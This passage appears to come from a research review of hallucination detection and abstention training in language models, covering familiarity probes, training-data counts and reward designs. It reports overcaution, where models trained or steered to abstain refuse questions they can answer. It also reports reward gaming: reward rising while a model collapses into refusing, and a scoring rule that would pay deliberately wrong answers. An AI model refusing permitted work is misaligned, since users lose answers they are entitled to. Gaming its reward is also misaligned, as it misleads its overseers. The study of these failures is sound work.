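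Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers to a question differ in meaning, looked better than concentration at detecting wrong answers, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87. But its test was easier because it included the obscure and invented athletes.

The signal almost never led the models to refuse or hedge. They gave 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, and an automated audit found only two refusals, both from the largest model, and one hedged answer. The request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged refusals, but it did not rule them out. Given the same questions, Gemma 4 12B refused all five times it was asked about 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. The difference probably comes from how developers trained the models to respond. Researchers have tried to train models to refuse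 in response to such signals.

The study has a single author. Each group has only 42 names, so small differences between models mean little. Claude models graded the answers and audited the refusals, and both the grading and the audit cover only athletes. The answers were sampled without a fixed seed, so a new run would give somewhat different counts of errors and refusals.

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) followed up by testing twelve models on 1,200 real names and 240 invented ones. The real names ranged from obscure to famous, in ten equal groups based on views of their Polish Wikipedia pages. On this much harder test, concentration separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.75 on the largest model from each of four families. A classifier given only the spelling reached 0.79, and a probe on the hidden states reached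 0.86 to 0.93. The spelling classifier had an advantage because it was trained on labelled names, but the high figures in the first study still seem to have depended on comparing invented names with very famous ones.

The wider range of names also made familiarity more useful for predicting errors, because familiarity varies too little among famous subjects to explain which answers are wrong. The largest Bielik model's share of correct answers rose from 6% for the least viewed group to 68% for the most viewed, and the probe achieved an AUROC of 0.764 at detecting names the model mostly got wrong.

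Brzezinka also steered Gemma 4 12B along the difference between its average activations for famous athletes and for obscure or invented ones. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing towards "familiar" reduced refusals about the others from 73% to zero, and the model fluently made up biographies instead. The largest of these edits was about 39% of the hidden state's length, compared with about 200% in the original steering of Gemma 2, but the study applied it at every token. As Che and Li's results show, controlling refusals this way does not establish that the same direction normally determines them.

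### Did the name occur in the training data?

Fame and page views are indirect measures of what was in a model's training data. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) tried to measure this more directly by using Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's entire training text, the Pile, is public, so researchers can search it for any name.

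The team took real subjects from a dataset of facts such as people's birthplaces and companies' headquarters. They had another language model replace each name with an invented one of similar background, such as an Australian-sounding name for an Australian cyclist. They trained probes to tell real names from invented ones using the hidden state at the name's last token. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, the probes reached AUROCs above 0.90. They worked best on layers just before the middle of the network.

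The labels, however, recorded whether a name was real or invented, not whether it occurred in the Pile. Srinivas and colleagues checked a sample of 1,000 names for each type of fact. The median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the type of fact, while the median invented name occurred at most twice. The labels are therefore a good approximation of whether a name occurred in the Pile, but the probe might have recognised the style of invented names rather than their rarity. The follow-up study of Polish names showed how well spelling alone can distinguish real names from invented ones. A stricter test would compare real names that occur in the training text with equally natural real names that do not.

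Pythia did not use this information to give safer answers. A model that has never seen a cyclist's name in training can still complete "was born in" with a vague but true phrase such as "his hometown", but the models usually named a specific place. The larger models assigned higher probability to specific false completions than to vague true ones, while the smaller models did the reverse. The researchers suggest that larger models have learned to be specific from news and encyclopedia text, which usually is.

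### Why a direction can succeed where a distance fails

A probe measures how far a hidden state lies along one direction, while Mahalanobis distance combines deviations along all directions. If familiar and unfamiliar names differ along only one direction, variation along the others can hide the difference. Relative Mahalanobis distance was meant to reduce this problem.

Suppose the hidden states for familiar names have 1,000 independent Gaussian features with mean 0 and variance 1. Unfamiliar names are the same except that one feature has mean 3. Someone who knows which feature to look at can separate the groups with an AUROC of

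Φ(3/√2) ≈ 0.98.

The squared distance averages 1,000 for familiar names and 1,009 for unfamiliar ones. But the difference between two randomly chosen names, one from each group, has a standard deviation of about 64, so the AUROC is only about

Φ(9/64) ≈ 0.56.

With 4,096 features it drops to 0.53. With 1,000 features, the shift would have to be about 12 standard deviations instead of 3 for the distance to match the direction's 0.98.

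The distance also does not measure which way a hidden state deviates. If half of the reference data are unfamiliar names, its AUROC falls to exactly 0.5, while the direction's is still 0.98. The distance's AUROC falls to the same value with an equal mixture of right and wrong answers. Fitting the Gaussian only to familiar names avoids this second problem but not the first.

Measurements on real hidden states partly support this. Galeone and colleagues split Gemma 2's late-layer hidden states for invented subjects into a part along a direction that marked them as invented and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was typically about 12 times as large, and much of it reflected the name itself, which the model was about to repeat. A Euclidean distance would therefore mostly measure the perpendicular part. A Mahalanobis distance is affected more by the number of irrelevant directions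 than by the size of the components along them. The same study found two nearly perpendicular directions that both detected invented subjects, so real differences span more than the single direction assumed in the calculation, which should help the distance somewhat.

None of these studies computed a Mahalanobis distance for the same names. The closest comparison is in Brzezinka's follow-up, where the probe beat concentration by about 0.2 on all four models, but concentration is a different kind of summary. Mahalanobis distance did poorly on HalluLens's invented things, but that result is also inconclusive because the test included no familiar names.

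Finding a direction requires labels, and the direction found depends on them. Labels based on the model's own answers, like those Ferrando and colleagues used, are closer to measuring knowledge than labels that only separate real names from invented ones. A direction can still apply quite widely. In the first Polish study, probes trained on one domain had average AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99 on the others. The lowest results, around 0.64, involved cities, whose questions began with "what is" instead of "who is". When Brzezinka used the same wording for writers and cities, a probe trained on writers scored at least 0.999 on cities. By contrast, when Dubanowska and colleagues moved detectors of wrong answers from RAGTruth to SQuAD, their scores fell to about 0.5.

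## Wrong answers about familiar subjects

The hidden states of the Polish models separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but the models got many of the famous ones wrong. By design, a density score should miss errors about such well-covered subjects. But its failures could also come from a badly chosen layer or a poor fit. Counting words in the training text avoids both problems. Because text consists of discrete tokens, the counts give probabilities rather than densities, and their ranking does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

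### What word counts predict

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, used RedPajama-INCITE, a family of models with a public training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. They indexed nearly all of the corpus and asked models with 3 and 7 billion parameters questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and CoQA. Only CoQA supplies a passage that contains the answer. They split each question into overlapping runs of one to five tokens, looked up how often each run occurred in the corpus, and averaged the counts. They did the same for the answers, using runs of one or two tokens. In the main results, they counted any answer that did not exactly match a reference answer as a hallucination, including some correct answers that were worded differently.

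For the 7-billion-parameter model, question counts alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of about 0.6 on TriviaQA and NQ-Open. On CoQA, question counts had no measurable relation to correctness, which makes sense because the passage supplies the answer. The probability the model assigned to its answer predicted hallucinations better than any count did. Very common answers were often wrong because many were stock phrases, while rarer answers tended to be real names and were more often right.

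Averaging phrase counts may hide part of the signal. One question in the paper asks which two authors were responsible for the Communist Manifesto, published on "Feb 21, 1848". In the indexed text, "21, 1848" occurs 4,649 times, "for the Communist" 56,306 times, and "Manifesto", which the model splits into three tokens, about 1.6 million times. These three counts average about 559,000, and deleting every mention of the date would lower that by less than 1%. A better average would still measure only how common the question's wording is, so it couldn't show whether the corpus contains the answer.

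Unusual wording does not imply missing knowledge either. In NQ-Open's questions, 21% of four-token sequences and 44% of five-token sequences never occur in the corpus. These include ordinary phrases such as "asked king to send him".

Zhang and colleagues tested what the counts add to answer probability by training small decision trees on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives the trees' accuracy on new answers, where guessing would score 0.5.

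| Dataset | Answer probability, single threshold | Answer probability, decision tree | Decision tree with counts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.762 | 0.773 | 0.781 |
| NQ-Open | 0.642 | 0.588 | 0.727 |
| CoQA | 0.697 | 0.712 | 0.728 |

The gains on TriviaQA and CoQA are under two percentage points, and part of them may come from the probability of the question, which the last column uses along with the counts. The gain on NQ-Open is larger, but results there varied widely between runs. The researchers inspected one of the trees and found that the counts had isolated a group of 57 wrong outputs. In the examples they print, the model had written only "Q:", copied from the format of the prompt. Catching such outputs is useful, but they are formatting failures, unrelated to how well the training data cover the subject.

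Counts work better for names. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses them to decide when a model should search Wikipedia. The system searches before answering if the names in the question occur fewer than 1,000 times on average in the 4-trillion-token corpus of the OLMo 2 models. It also checks each sentence the model writes and searches again if the sentence links two names that never occur near each other in the corpus.

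On questions that require combining several facts, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model got 20.1% exactly right without searching and 32.7% with this system. The best competing method, which relied on the model's own uncertainty, reached 25.3%. The check on rare names alone reached 27.6% with 0.76 searches per question, compared with 23.7% for searching once on every question. These figures measure detection indirectly, since they also depend on what the searches found. But they are good evidence that rarity in the training data can reveal a knowledge gap, at least when the rare thing is the subject of the question.

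The second check can flag a claim that links two names that never occur together, since the model has little basis for linking them, but a claim that passes can still be false. The system counts pairs of names and ignores the relation between them, because people word relations in too many ways. "Obama" and "Chicago" occur together very often, so the false claim that Obama was born in Chicago would pass.

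### Associations that make wrong answers look certain

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied misleading associations like the one between Obama and Chicago, using artificial data so they could control the strength of the association. They generated 20,000 invented people, each with a first, middle and last name and six attributes, including birth city, university and employer. With probability ρ, a person received the attribute value linked to their surname, and otherwise a random one. They trained small models similar to GPT-2 on 50 descriptions of each of 10,000 people, then taught the models to answer questions about half of those people.

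To test detectors, the researchers took 2,000 people from the training data and created new people by changing the middle names. They asked the models where everyone was born, and the detectors had to separate answers about the original people from answers about the altered ones. Some detectors did well when ρ was 0, but most, including perplexity and a linear probe on the hidden states, did badly when it was 0.9. The results were similar when the researchers added the invented people to the training of SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model.

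Perplexity fails to separate guesses from memories because a guess can have almost the same perplexity as a memorised fact. Suppose there are 100 possible birth cities, each a single token. A memorised birthplace has a perplexity close to 1. If ρ is 0, the best guess about a new person has a probability of 1/100 and a perplexity of 100. If ρ is 0.9, the city linked to the surname has a probability of 0.9 + 0.1/100 = 0.901 and a perplexity of about 1.1.

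Wang and colleagues also proved a version of this for a simple regression model whose training inputs lie evenly over a sphere. In some regions 99% of the inputs share a label, and elsewhere the labels are random. As the training set grows, the model becomes confident about new points in the regular regions, so a confidence threshold accepts them as if they were training examples. Density would not help, because the inputs are equally dense everywhere. A model that only memorised its training points would be easy to check, but it could not generalise.

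However, these results concern recognition more than error. The altered people have no true birthplace, so the researchers counted every answer about them as a hallucination. If a new person came from the same process with ρ at 0.9, the guess based on the surname would be right 90.1% of the time. This is like inferring that a baker from a village near Kraków speaks Polish. The guess would be wrong for the other 9.9%, and nothing in the model distinguishes them from unknown people who follow the pattern.

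The second half of the study used real questions and graded the answers. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and the models were GPT-5, DeepSeek V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. The researchers asked each question ten times and took the most common answer. They then measured how strongly Wikipedia associates the names and terms in the question with those in the answer:

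association = articles that mention both / articles that mention either.

They sorted the answers into five groups by this measure. In groups with stronger associations, the models rated their confidence higher and repeated the same answer more often. True facts also produce associations, and the averages appear to combine right and wrong answers, so this result alone is not alarming. The test of detectors is more informative because it compares right answers with wrong ones. With GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every detector did worse as the association grew stronger, and most were barely better than guessing in the group with the strongest associations.

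One error was about the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve. When asked which academic society elected her in 2020, the model named the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The association between "computer scientist" and the wrong society was 0.0785, about eight times that for the right one. A density score that reflected how often such terms occur together would have made the wrong answer look more familiar. The error also fits the suggestion by Agnimo and colleagues that a hallucination is an ordinary sample from the model.

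Every detector in the study got worse, even the linear probe, which was trained on labelled examples. None of the detectors was a density score.

### Facts that a model has but does not use

Adve's election may have been in the training data, but one wrong answer cannot show whether the model had learned it. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models know the facts behind their wrong answers by asking about those facts separately. They paired scientists with similar Wikipedia profiles and had Gemini write a description that fits both, followed by one fact that rules out one of them. One example describes a prominent theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and was a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model must choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the correct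 answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model directly whether Einstein won that prize and whether Witten did.

They gave 2,925 such choices to four models, each tested at two reasoning levels and without web search. The table groups the models' errors by how many of the two direct questions the model had answered correctly. The last column is the error rate on choices where the model had answered both correctly.

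| Model and setting | All errors | Both direct answers right | One right | Neither right | Error rate when both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 699 | 424 | 266 | 9 | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 182 | 66 | 107 | 9 | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 1,089 | 600 | 468 | 21 | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 309 | 140 | 152 | 17 | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 73 | 57 | 16 | 0 | 2.0% |
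| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | 92 | 74 | 18 | 0 | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 344 | 198 | 134 | 12 | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 300 | 159 | 133 | 8 | 6.2% |

With low thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both direct questions correctly for 76.34% of the choices and still picked the wrong scientist in 18.99% of those cases. These wrong picks make up 61% of its errors. Hu and colleagues also report that complete ignorance, meaning two wrong direct answers, accounts for only 1.29% of its errors. The highest share for any model is 5.50%, for DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner.

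Ignorance could matter more than the 5.50% suggests. The direct questions ask for yes or no, and the two correct answers are always opposite. A model that knows neither fact and says "no" to both gets exactly one right, so it does not count as completely ignorant. With low thinking, Claude got exactly one direct answer right for 667 choices, and it said "no" both times for 489 of them. If every error with at least one wrong direct answer involved missing knowledge, ignorance would have contributed to 39% of Claude's errors at this setting and 55% of DeepSeek Reasoner's.

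The finding that models err despite having the facts is more secure. A model guessing blindly on both direct questions is as likely to get both wrong as both right. Claude with low thinking got both wrong for only 25 of the 2,925 choices, so luck should explain only about 25 of the 2,233 for which it got both right, too few to account for the 424 errors.

With both scientists' full profiles in the prompt, six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models could therefore compare two people when given the facts, so their errors came from failing to recall and use the right fact while choosing. More thinking helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, GPT a little and Gemini not at all. Gemini's low error rates may also be partly due to its role in writing the questions. All four models now have stronger successors.

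Hu and colleagues blame these errors on associations between people and attributes such as awards or universities. They could not check this against the training data, which are not public, but they ruled out a simple preference for famous names. With low thinking, Claude erred on 17.4% of the choices in which the wrong scientist was more famous and 34.2% of the rest. Familiarity with a subject does reduce errors, though it does not prevent them. All eight configurations made fewer errors when at least one of the two scientists was in the top 1% for fame.

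A second set of 500 questions required no stored facts beyond common sense. They resemble the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, which many models answer "walk" because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek Chat. The training data have no gap here for a measure of coverage to detect.

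Errors about the scientists were hard to detect. The researchers tested six detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and separately scored the choices for which the model had both facts. On these, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.518, and the best detector, a classifier trained on hidden states, had 0.730. A fact-checking model that compared the answers with both scientists' profiles reached 0.926, but a developer with the profiles could have put them in the prompt instead.

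Models can also fail to recall facts they have stored when the questions are not about similar people. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it in the original article. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four separate questions about it, two of which reversed the fact by asking for the subject. The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 26–34% without thinking.

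The definitions widen this gap, because a fact counts as stored with one success but as known only with four. But *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) also found that many factual errors begin with a wrong first token, and that the model completes the right answer when given the correct first token. That token reveals part of the answer, so not every error it fixes was a failure of recall.

Rarity still mattered in the study by Calderon and colleagues, mainly for recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. A low count in the training data would therefore have been a reasonable sign that the model might answer wrongly, but a poor reason for it to refuse, because thinking raised recall of the rare facts by about 20 percentage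 points.

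## Teaching a model to abstain: which signal should decide

A model that refuses every question makes no mistakes, so abstention training has to weigh the cost of a wrong answer against the value of a right one. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns −c and "I don't know" earns r. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)c on average. This is more than r only if

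p > (r + c) / (1 + c).

With r = 0, the threshold is 1/2 for c = 1 and 3/4 for c = 3. A model with a 60% chance of being right should therefore answer in the first case and abstain in the second.

Density alone does not give the probability that an answer is right. To learn how often answers at a Mahalanobis distance of 1,050 are right, for example, a developer could grade a sample of answers and calculate the share that are right at each distance. That requires correctness labels, and it helps only if the share changes with distance. If distance ranks answers no better than guessing, as on PreciseWikiQA, the share will usually be about the same at every distance, and a rule based on distance will have the model answer either every question or none.

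A probe trained on graded answers can estimate the probability that a model's final answer will be right. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained one to make this estimate at every token of a solution. The model stops writing when the estimate falls below r, the threshold when c = 0. Phi-3, a small model, normally gets 16% of the competition problems in OlympiadBench right. When it abstained on 90% of them using the probe, 64% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the other methods tested.

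### Relabelling the training questions

The simplest way to train a model to abstain is to change the answers it learns from. R-Tuning, a method from 2023, asks the model questions with known answers, replaces the target with "I don't know" wherever the model was wrong, and fine-tunes the model on the result. Later methods refine the signal but still base it on correctness. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) samples several answers to each question and weights training by the share that are correct. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) uses hidden states, but measures their distance from the boundary of a probe trained on right and wrong answers. Even *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) defines an unfamiliar question by how badly the pretrained model answers it.

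A density score could replace the correctness labels in this procedure. To see how accurate it would have to be, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. R-Tuning would relabel exactly those 300. Without labels, a developer might relabel the 300 questions with the highest scores, where a high score means low density. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, the gap between their means is √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) standard deviations, which is 0.36 for an AUROC of 0.60 and 1.81 for 0.90.

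The table shows what the developer would relabel. The last two columns give the total rewards, with r = 0, if the trained model refuses exactly the relabelled questions and answers the rest as before.

| AUROC of the score | Errors relabelled | Right answers relabelled | Total reward, c = 1 | Total reward, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relabelling | 0 | 0 | 400 | −200 |
| 0.50 | 90 | 210 | 280 | −140 |
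| 0.60 | 117 | 183 | 334 | −32 |
| 0.67 | 137 | 163 | 374 | 48 |
| 0.90 | 219 | 81 | 538 | 376 |

With an AUROC of 0.60, the trained model withholds 117 wrong answers and 183 right ones. If c = 1, it would have scored better without the training. If c = 3, the training helps, but refusing every question would score higher, at 0. With an AUROC of 0.90, the model withholds 219 wrong answers and 81 right ones, and the training improves the score substantially in both cases.

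Real density scores could do more harm than the table suggests, because their mistakes follow a pattern. For example, a model trained on a score that flags misspelled questions could learn to refuse all such questions.

The model's own confidence is a stronger signal that also needs no labels. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, measured it as the average log probability of the tokens in each answer. They computed this once, before training, and relabelled the questions with the lowest values. For the other questions, they used the model's own answer as the training target, whether it was right or wrong. They tested six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 700 short factual questions about subjects absent from the training set.

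Before training, the confidence score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86. After training on this score, the models made about as few errors as models trained on R-Tuning-style labels when both answered a similar share of questions. Llama 3.1 8B got 44.5% of the questions wrong before training. After training on its own confidence, it answered 38% of the questions and got 16.4% of those wrong, compared with 14.9% for the version trained on labels. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference between the two methods.

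Both versions abstained very often. Confidence training cut Llama's wrong answers per 1,000 questions from 445 to about 62, but it also cut its right answers from 555 to about 318. The smaller Qwen models answered fewer than 10% of the questions.

Asaria and colleagues also tried training harder on the low-confidence questions instead of relabelling them, but this did not reduce errors. The main weakness of relabelling is that the model trains on its own wrong answer whenever that answer was probable. Misleading associations, like the one between Obama and Chicago, can produce such confident errors.

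### Rewarding "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning can apply the three rewards directly. The model answers a question several times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the better-rewarded responses more likely. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* with two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen 3 4B, on four-option medical exam questions with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. They kept c at 1 and varied r. The table shows percentages of the test questions.

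| r | Answering pays if p exceeds | Granite: right | Granite: wrong | Granite: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 | 51 | 0 | 61 | 39 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 | 46 | 7 | 60 | 33 | 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 | 6 | 78 | 56 | 27 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 48 | 10 | 41 |

The first row matches the formula's prediction, because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining is never better than answering. As r increased, Qwen gradually abstained more often. Granite hardly abstained at r = −0.25, abstained on most questions at r = 0 and abstained on all of them at r = 0.3. Yet about 71% of the answers it still gave at r = 0 were right, which is above the 0.65 threshold for r = 0.3, so it should have kept giving them there. There were only about 100 test questions, so these percentages are rough.

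On open-ended mathematics problems, the same training did not teach Granite to abstain. The original model said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of the problems, so there was almost never an abstention to reward. Fine-tuning the model to abstain before reinforcement learning solved this, but it worked better to teach abstention on random questions than on those the model had got wrong. With a random 30% of the questions, the final model got 35% right and 26% wrong. With the questions it had got wrong, as in R-Tuning, it got 21% right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues suspect that the R-Tuning version started with too many refusals, around 60%, and never recovered. An accurate signal can therefore still give poor results if it marks too many questions.

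Reinforcement learning samples several attempts at each question, so it also provides an estimate of p. TruthRL, a leading method, does not use this estimate and gives every abstention a reward of 0. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the value of abstaining depend on the results of the other attempts. Out of eight attempts, it takes those in which the model answered, computes the share p̂ that were right, and adds 1 − 2p̂ to the training signal for each abstention.

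If the model answered six times, was right once and abstained twice, then p̂, the share of its answers that were right, is 1/6, and each abstention gains 0.67. If five of the six answers were right, each abstention loses 0.67. The researchers apply this adjustment after comparing the eight rewards. When they changed the reward itself instead, the signal for correct answers to hard questions became weaker, and accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

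The evidence for TIAR is thin. It had a better abstention score than TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets, close to what chance would give, and the results come from a single training run. The abstract reports the best scores in five of six categories, but the results section reports first place in only one category with Llama and two with Qwen. The measure is also unavailable when it might matter most, because p̂ is undefined if the model abstains in all eight attempts.

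### How a model can learn to refuse everything

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explained in August how three-way rewards can silence a model on questions it can answer. Let a be the probability that the model answers instead of abstaining. An internal score v determines it through the logistic function, a = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). With r = 0, training changes v in proportion to

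a(1 − a) · [ p − (1 − p)c − β(v − v₀) ].

The first two terms in the brackets are the expected reward for answering. The last term pulls v back towards its original value v₀ with strength β, and developers usually rely on this pull to keep a model from drifting too far. But all of these terms are multiplied by a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. Once a model has almost stopped answering, the reward for resuming and the pull towards its old behaviour both have almost no effect.

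If every question had its own v, the model would keep answering the easy ones, because their expected reward is positive. In a real model the questions share parameters, so training the model to abstain on hard questions also lowers v for easy ones. The model risks abstaining on easy questions too when answering everything would lose points on average, that is, when its accuracy is below the threshold. Granite's results fit this account. It originally got 47% of the medical questions right, below the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.65 at which it mostly or completely stopped answering. Qwen started at 67.5%, above both thresholds.

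Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen 2.5 1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions. They tracked 500 easy questions that the model got right 94–97% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps, almost never answered for about 6,000 more, and then began to answer again. The average reward rises towards 0 during such a collapse, so a developer who watches only the reward would see steady improvement.

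A common training method can also change the penalty without the developer noticing. Many systems subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model abstains in seven of eight attempts and answers once. The answer's adjusted reward is √7, or about 2.6, if it is right and −2.6 if it is wrong, whether c is 1 or 3. When answers are this rare, a model with c set to 3 trains as if c were 1, and the threshold drops from 3/4 to 1/2. TruthRL and TIAR avoid this problem because they already set c to 1. Che and colleagues suggest that the two methods may also have avoided collapse because their training questions were not hard enough on average to trigger it.

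Their remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence s, between 0 and 1. Each answer earns

2Y + 1 − (Y − s)²,

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The developer then withholds answers whose confidence is below the threshold. The squared term rewards honest confidence but would be dangerous without the first term. A model that is right 30% of the time and honestly reports 0.3 would earn 0.79 on average from the rest of the formula, while a model that deliberately gave wrong answers and reported 0 would earn 1.

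With this method, the share of questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers used a linear probe to read confidence from hidden states and did not test confidence the model states in words. They also built the mix of questions to meet the conditions for collapse. The model chose between answering and refusing at its first token, so refusals in free-form text may behave differently.

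### Training for accuracy and abstaining afterwards

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) questioned whether a model needs to learn to abstain. They compared methods at the same coverage (the share of questions answered), because a model can lower its error rate just by answering fewer questions. They then asked whether TruthRL makes fewer errors because it is better at choosing which questions to refuse or because it gives better answers.

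TruthRL's advantage came mostly from changing the model's answers, because it corrected more than it made wrong. The starting model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL refused. When semantic entropy was used to choose the same number of questions to refuse, with no abstention training, the figure was 84.6%. Using the model's answer probability gave only 59.5%.

The researchers therefore trained the model only for accuracy, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. Their method, TAPS, then fits a probe to the trained model's hidden states and withholds the answers the probe rated least likely to be right. The next table gives the percentage of wrong answers at matched coverage, averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions. UCPO is another reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the reward for abstaining.

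| Compared at the coverage of | That method | Starting model with semantic entropy | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 23.6 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL (r = 0) | 26.9 | 31.3 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 24.6 | 22.6 |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than the starting model paired with a good uncertainty score, so a developer could have skipped both methods. TAPS was only slightly better than TruthRL. It made fewer errors in 17 of 27 comparisons with three versions of TruthRL, and its advantage came from the one reasoning model in the study.

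TAPS is also easier to adjust, because a developer can change the threshold at any time. Raising TruthRL's reward r from −0.5 to 0.5 should raise the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75, but coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tries to solve this by stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt, which in principle lets one model follow different thresholds.

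### Probes as rewards

The probe in TAPS only filters finished answers, but a probe can also provide the reward during training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (February 2026) used probes to teach Gemma 3 12B to correct itself in long factual answers. They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims with web search, then trained probes to predict its verdicts. Two probes find claims and flag the doubtful ones. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim, and two more probes score its retractions and corrections.

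Hallucinations fell by 58%, but most of that came from steps outside the model's ordinary answers:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer while the model was still writing, after which it made fewer mistakes in the rest of the text.
- 13 came from the corrections and retractions fixing the flagged claims themselves.

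The full reduction requires the probes to keep running after training and the model to write 32 versions of each correction so that the probes can pick the best. With monitoring and inserted corrections but no training, the reduction was about 31%. The monitor caught just over half of the hallucinations. However, the trained model made about as many claims as before, so it had not simply become vaguer. Running the probes for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini as the grader throughout.

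### A score before the answer

Probes and repeated attempts both require graded answers, and repeated attempts are slow. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score called Internal Confidence that needs neither labels nor a generated answer. To compute it, researchers prompt the model with a yes-or-no question about whether it can answer a query accurately. Without generating a reply, they convert the model's hidden states at several layers and tokens into probabilities of "yes". The score is a weighted average of these probabilities, with the most weight on the last layer and the last token.

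The score's average AUROC on general knowledge, science and school mathematics was 0.598 for Phi-3, 0.642 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.671 for Qwen 2.5 14B. With Qwen on the mathematics questions, the score reached 0.668 in 0.3 seconds per question, while sequence probability reached 0.685 but took 25 seconds because the model had to write its solution. Chen and colleagues used the score to decide when to look something up or pass a question to a larger model, where a false alarm wastes only some time and money. An AUROC of 0.67 is weak for relabelling, since in the example with 1,000 questions it would suppress 163 right answers and catch 137 errors.

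Researchers can also make a model refuse more or less often without training it, by steering its hidden states along a direction for unknown entities. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) did this with fictional names in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*.

### Why a fitted density goes stale

No published study appears to have trained a language model to abstain using a density fitted to its hidden states. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) uses hidden-state geometry to decide when to abstain, but it does so after training and measures how strongly the network updates a state, not how common the state is. Asaria and colleagues briefly tried an energy score, which some researchers use as a rough substitute for input density, and found that it did no better than answer probability.

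One obstacle is that training changes the model's hidden states, while density scores like those that Agnimo and colleagues tested keep a fixed reference. Fine-tuning can therefore move familiar questions away from the reference even though the model knows as much as before.

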